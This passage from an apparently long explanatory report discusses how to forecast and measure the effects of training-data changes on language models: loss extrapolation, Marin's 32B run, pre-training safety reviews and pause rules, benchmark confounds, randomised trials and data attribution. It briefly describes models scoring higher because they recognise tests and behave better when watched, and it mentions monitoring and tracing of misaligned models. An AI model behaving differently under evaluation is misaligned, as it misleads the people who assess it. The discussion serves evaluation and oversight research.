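In an invented example, the loss starts at 1.20 and reaches 1.10 after a fifth of the run. The forecast for the final loss is 0.99 with r = 3 and 1.06 with r = 6. Both curves pass through the two measured points and differ by only 0.007 halfway between those points, so ordinary noise could hide which curve is right. The developer can narrow the forecast by taking the curve's shape from finished smaller runs with the same data mix and learning-rate schedule, or by waiting for more of the run.

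If the extrapolated final loss falls outside the registered interval, that is a reason to investigate while a saved checkpoint can still be useful. But the extrapolation assumes that the rest of the run goes to plan, and it covers only loss.

### Marin's changes to a 32-billion-parameter run

Marin's 8B run went through five unplanned phases, and the project then scaled up much of the same recipe to 32 billion parameters. Marin's account of that run shows how useful a saved checkpoint can be.

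The loss spiked far more often in Marin's larger run than it had at 8 billion parameters. The team limited the size of training steps and skipped suspicious ones, which at best made the spikes smaller. By step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer avoid the spikes. It tried rebuilding the optimiser's records and switching to another optimiser, but both failed. It then kept the weights from step 80,000 and added QK-Norm, which controls the size of certain numbers inside the model. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes stopped. Marin had left QK-Norm out because the 8B run and a trial at 70 billion parameters had been stable without it.

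The first attempt at a final cooldown, called Bison, began at step 160,000. The finished model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K because the training data included GSM8K's test questions. Contamination usually raises a score, but these copies were in a different format from the standard test, on which the model did badly. The team had already changed its code to remove the file with these questions, but the run used an older stored copy. An intervention can fail in the same way, so a developer should check the files that a run reads as well as the code that prepares them.

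The team also saw the training loss jump near step 190,000 while the loss on held-out text stayed steady. They traced the jump to poor shuffling, which had put related documents close together.

It went back to step 160,000 and ran a second cooldown, Mantis, with better shuffling and different mathematics data.

| Test | Bison | Mantis |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7% | 69.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3% | 42.7% |
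| Average of 19 tests | 63.0% | 65.2% |

Repeating the cooldown took 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the 6.4 trillion used to train the final model. Without the checkpoint, the team would have had to choose between keeping the flawed model and repeating the whole run. But the comparison can't show how much each fix helped, because the team made both at once. The team also added educational Python code to Mantis partway through, which may explain much of the programming improvement. To measure the effect of one intervention, a developer needs a branch that differs only in that intervention.

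### Review before training and before release

Most published safety rules focus on the finished model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, compares 12 companies' policies on elements that include conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months that covers public models and certain internal ones.

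By then the data has already had its effect, but some newer rules apply earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. People and automated tools review the training data, and staff adjust the graders that set rewards. A colleague writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

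According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove its influence on later models. Such tracing would have helped with the goblins, which spread through reused answers.

These guidelines would cover a changed reward, but because they concern reinforcement learning, a new filter on the pretraining corpus might not trigger a review. Data review also has limits, since researchers predicted side effects poorly in the test by Ye and colleagues. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. The search could cover pretraining too, though it would find text that openly contradicts the constitution more easily than text with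 a hidden side effect.

A forecast can also trigger a rule. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of AI progress or is expected to. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in November Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models", although it did not think its newest released model had met it.

Outsiders have little information about a run before it starts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies disclose the expected dates, the compute and a description of the pretraining data. A description that named major interventions would let outsiders prepare their own tests.

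### Binding thresholds, false alarms and delay

People find reasons to continue a run once they have invested in it, and a binding threshold set in advance makes that harder. It also gives weight to small warnings like the early goblin counts.

The main drawback is false alarms. In the example at the start of this section, half of the interventions that fail the test are good ones. That is acceptable when a missed harm is ten times as large as the benefit of a good intervention. But if only 2% of interventions are harmful, as in the earlier example of screening 1,000 datasets, more than 90% of failures are false alarms. Going ahead after a failure is then still worthwhile, and a rule that cancelled every intervention that failed would lower the expected value from 7.8 to 7.4. A second, different test would be a better response to a first alarm. Vetoes have the same drawback. If three reviewers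 each independently block 10% of good runs by mistake, together they block 27%.

Delay can also cancel out the value of a test. In the example, if each week of delay subtracts 0.5, a test worth 2.4 doesn't justify a five-week wait. Real delays can be longer. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August and a longer hold on the largest planned run while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI estimates that its new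 monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers.

Competition is also Anthropic's reason for not binding itself unconditionally. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. To get around the problem of stopping alone, *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test, the others also pause related work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

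That dispute is about stopping a whole run. Dropping one intervention is usually much less disruptive, because the developer can still train on schedule with its old data. A binding rule is therefore easier to justify for an optional change to pretraining, where a mistake is expensive to undo, than for a reward that the developer could correct within weeks. The rule is harder to justify when the change is itself a safety measure, since leaving it out may be riskier.

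The developer with 600,000 stories about AIs admitting mistakes could set such a rule in its registration. It would leave the stories out if the midtraining branch with them falsely confesses to mistakes at least 5 percentage points more often than the branch with neutral stories, and a second test confirms this. Dropping the stories would not delay the model, because the neutral branch would already be trained.

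## Checking released models for the predicted effect

A developer that keeps a neutral branch can measure the effect of its stories by comparing two models that differ only in those stories. Outsiders rarely get such a pair. They see one model, then its successor some months later, and have to work out how much of the difference between them came from the change they care about.

### What a benchmark series can tell an advocate

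CompassionBench is a public leaderboard that ranks frontier models by how well they reason about animal welfare. Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), the organisation behind the animal-welfare documents of Brazilek and Tidmarsh, launched it in February 2026. CaML aims to test every major model within days of release, according to its *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models*.

Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did worst and its successor, Opus 4.6, did best. CaML believes the improvement came from an explicit instruction in Claude's constitution about not harming animals. This is plausible, but a new release usually also has new training data and new post-training, and CaML had no copy of Opus 4.6 trained without the instruction for comparison.

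An advocate can use other companies' scores on the leaderboard as a rough control. Suppose one company's score rises by 20 points while the others rise by 6 on average. The 6 points probably reflect something that affected the whole industry. The remaining 14 could come from anything that company changed or, with only one such company, from chance.

The scores must also come from the same test. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* explains that the first version of the benchmark, which CaML did not build, penalized answers for enabling illegal acts such as rescuing animals but treated legal intensive farming as neutral. CaML's replacement, ANIMA, has since grown from 26 questions to 115. CaML has reported scores of 0.358, 0.723 and 0.768 for versions of one small Llama model trained on its documents. The training differed between these reports, but the gaps are still a reason not to combine scores from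 different dates into one trend.

One of the leaderboard's two grading models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents that Brazilek and Tidmarsh used for training. A model trained on those documents might score well partly because it writes like the grading model.

CompassionBench is still useful for choosing a model today, showing a company that it lags behind, and spotting sudden changes worth investigating. CaML has better evidence about its own documents than about Opus, because it compared a model with and without those documents.

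### Test recognition and live search

A new model may score higher only because it recognises more tests. Suppose two models both behave well 80% of the time when they recognise a test and 50% of the time when they don't. The older one recognises 20% of the tests and scores 56%. The newer one recognises 60% and scores 68%, which is 12 points higher even though the two behave the same in ordinary use.

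CaML found that the questions in the original benchmark were sometimes obviously a test. It has since added a less obvious test, described in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight*, in which a model books trips for a user who never mentions animals. The score depends on what the model buys.

Live web search causes a different mistake. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The preprints thanked the crew of the Starship Enterprise, but chatbots still came to suggest the disease to users who had ruled out more likely causes. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show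 how text gets from Common Crawl into a model.

The chatbots may have found the pages through search rather than learned about them in training. Futurism describes a reporter who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Gemini repeated it within 24 hours, far too soon for any model to have trained on it.

Even with search switched off, a model might describe any medical-sounding name as a disease. Osmanovic Thunström could have checked for this by inventing ten diseases, writing about five chosen at random, and asking the chatbots about all ten.

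### Randomised publication

In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley used this design to find out whether Wikipedia influences scientists. PhD students wrote 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley uploaded about half, chosen at random, and held back the rest. They then measured how closely the wording of journal papers resembled each article before and after that date.

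Similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.041 percentage points, while similarity to the articles the researchers had held back fell by 0.077 points because the language used in chemistry was becoming less like theirs. The difference, 0.118 points, corresponds to about one meaningful word in every 830. Without the held-back articles, the researchers would have found only the 0.041-point rise, about a third of the effect.

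Wikipedia's editors rejected some of the uploaded articles and merged others into existing pages. Thompson and Hanley still counted every article they had assigned to Wikipedia as uploaded in its original form, which is called an intent-to-treat analysis. Leaving out the rejected articles would have spoiled the comparison, because nobody knows which of the held-back articles the editors would have rejected.

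A second wave of 45 articles on econometrics got less than a thirtieth as many views per article, too few for a useful test. Another team improved randomly chosen articles about small European cities and found that tourism to those cities rose compared with a control group, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026). Both trials relied on human readers, so they support the design but don't show how strongly a language model would respond.

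### Difference-in-differences

The charity with stories about AIs admitting mistakes could use the same design. It would list 40 kinds of mistake, such as misquoting a source or deleting the wrong file, and write stories about all of them. It would publish the stories about 20 randomly chosen kinds and keep the rest private. Later it would test two models from one company, one trained before publication and one after, and count how often each admits a mistake.

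| Kinds of mistake | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories published | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Stories kept private | 31% | 37% | +6 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(42 − 30) − (37 − 31) = 6 points

Comparing the two models on the published kinds alone would have given 12 points, twice as much. The estimate depends on these assumptions:

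- Parallel trends. Without the stories, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Choosing at random makes this true on average, though one draw can still be unlucky.
- No anticipation. The earlier model had not trained on any of the stories.
- One measure. Both models face the same questions, settings and judge. If the later model recognises more tests, this cancels out as long as it affects both groups equally.
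- No spillover. The published stories don't change how the model handles the other kinds of mistake.

Spillover is the hardest of these to avoid. Suppose the stories also raised the private group by 4 points. Without them, that group would have reached only 33%, a rise of 2 points, and the published group would have reached 32%. The real effect on the published group is then 10 points, so the estimate of 6 is too low. If the stories made the model equally more honest about every kind of mistake, the estimate would be zero, even though the charity would like this result best. The design therefore suits facts and narrow habits better than general character. To test a general value, a group of charities could draw lots for which of several unrelated values to write about.

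The estimate is also uncertain. If the change from one model to the next has a standard deviation of 8 points across kinds of mistake, the standard error is 8 × √(2/20), or about 2.5 points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. Asking more questions about the same 40 kinds would help only a little, while doubling the number of kinds would narrow the range by almost a third.

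Some of the stories will never reach the training data. If the charity finds that the model trained on stories about only half of the published kinds, and the stories it did not train on had no effect, then the average effect for the kinds it did train on would be 6 / 0.5 = 12 points.

Repeating the test on other companies' models would show whether the effect depends on one company's methods. But if all developers happen to be improving on the 20 published kinds anyway, every company's models would show the same false effect. The charity can guard against this by publishing the private stories a year later. If the stories work, results for the second group should then catch up with those for the first.

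### Trials inside training runs

Researchers have run randomised trials of this kind on language models, though they inserted the text into their own training runs instead of publishing it and waiting for a company to collect it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, which had 100 billion tokens.

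Models memorised less from the same number of copies when the corpus was five times larger. The larger models needed fewer copies. The 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten the insertions by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter of its run. It retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

The team also trained models without any insertions to check for spillover onto questions it had left out. It found little on most tests. On Winogrande, a test of pronouns, models trained with the insertions did worse on unseen questions than models trained without them, and worst on near-copies of the questions they had trained on. Closely matched topics therefore aren't always the best controls, because what a model learns about one can change its answers about the other.

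*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applied difference-in-differences to existing models. Training runs shuffle their text, so when a model reaches each passage is random. The researchers measured how much better the model predicted a passage after training on it, then subtracted its improvement over the same period on text outside the training data. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and results from smaller models in the same family predicted well how much they memorised.

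The effect of a single passage can fade before anyone tests the finished model. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small models, some of which saw one of two 194-token passages once, near the start. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one, by about 0.04 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). At the end of training, the researchers could not detect a difference for either passage. For one passage, they could have detected an effect of 0.025 nats, so most of the original gain had probably gone. For the other, they could have detected only effects above 0.079 nats, so they could have missed the original gain even if all of it remained.

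### Data attribution

Instead of starting from an intervention and looking for its effect, researchers can start from a model's behaviour and look for the training examples that caused it. This is data attribution. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

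I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training example, and q is the text to trace back to its source, such as a model's answer. As in the learning-rate formula, ∇L is a gradient and H describes the curvature of the loss, here averaged over the training data. The score is high when weight changes that help with z also help with q. H⁻¹ reduces the score where the curvature is high, because the rest of the data constrains a weight there and removing one example hardly moves it.

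In a toy model with two weights, let ∇L(z) = (2, 1) and ∇L(q) = (1, 2), with a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing ∇L(z) by the curvatures gives (0.5, 1), so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. With 1,000 training examples, removing z would raise the loss on q by about 2.5 / 1,000 = 0.0025.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. H is also far too large to calculate exactly, so every practical method approximates or avoids it.

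Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models. To know which text a model had learned from, they trained it with and without the text that carried a grammatical pattern or a fact, and kept the questions that only the model trained with that text got right. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training examples contained the pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. Many of the other high-scoring examples were related to the question, such as sentences that mentioned Paris but not France.

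Attribution is harder when many documents repeat the same message, as they do in some campaigns. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts. An attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but under 10% when 50 did. The evidence in a document often lies in a few words, and averaging over the whole text hides it. The standard loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts with confidence, including those that state the fact. Correcting for both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

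*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents the most accurate method so far. It works back through every step of training to calculate how the final result depends on each example. When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the examples used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the losses after retraining. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. But MAGIC needs a record of the whole training process and a separate calculation for each question, a burden that *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce. MAGIC also predicts the result of repeating the same run with the same random choices, so a forecast for a new run would have to average over several seeds.

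All these methods need the model's weights and training text, and MAGIC also needs the order of the text and the optimiser's settings. Outsiders can therefore use them on open projects such as Olmo 3 and Marin, but not on Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI can use them internally, though OpenAI needed only a simpler comparison of reward scores to trace the goblin references in its models' output.

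High influence scores are best treated as suggestions for an experiment. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that in language models these scores often correspond only weakly to the effects of changing the data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose a direct test that involves editing the suspected documents, returning to a checkpoint from before the model trained on them, and repeating that stretch of training. Their trials confirmed that documents mentioning two things together help a model learn the link between them, but the documents they identified did not fully explain what the models knew.

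### Revising the next forecast

Once the developer knows the effect on the finished model, it can record how far off each leading indicator was. In this invented record, a developer has trained large models on four interventions and used its proxy models to forecast each effect, once with a two-choice test and once with a set of small tasks.

| Intervention | Measured effect | Two-choice forecast | Miss | Task forecast | Miss |
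|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 | +12 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 5 | 12 | +7 | 9 | +4 |
| C | 9 | 15 | +6 | 7 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 9 | +7 | 5 | +3 |

The two-choice test's forecasts were 8 points too high on average, compared with 0.75 for the tasks, but its errors were slightly more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points against 3.2. If the test predicts 18 points for the next intervention, the developer can subtract 8 and forecast 10, with an 80% interval of about 5 to 15 based on the spread of past errors. If the tasks predict 9 points, subtracting 0.75 gives a forecast of about 8, with an 80% interval of 2 to 14.

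Four results are too few to show which kind of correction is right. The measured effects add up to 24 points and the two-choice forecasts to 56, so the developer could instead multiply each new forecast by 24/56, which would reduce the forecast of 18 points to 7.7. The developer should register one of these rules before the next run and score the other alongside it.

A forecast can miss even when the indicator is sound. If the dose fell short, the developer should apply the rule it registered for that. The measured effect also has error. The charity's estimate of 6 points has a plausible range of 1 to 11, so it would not count against a forecast of 9.

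An explanation for a failed prediction needs its own test. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) found that its small models tended to assume that causes have positive effects. The researchers retrained the models on data in which the direction varied, and predicted in advance that the bias on an outside benchmark would fall to zero. It fell only from 0.233 to 0.21. They published the failure and now suggest that the bias has two layers, only one of which the retraining removed. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it should count as a new forecast until another experiment tests it.
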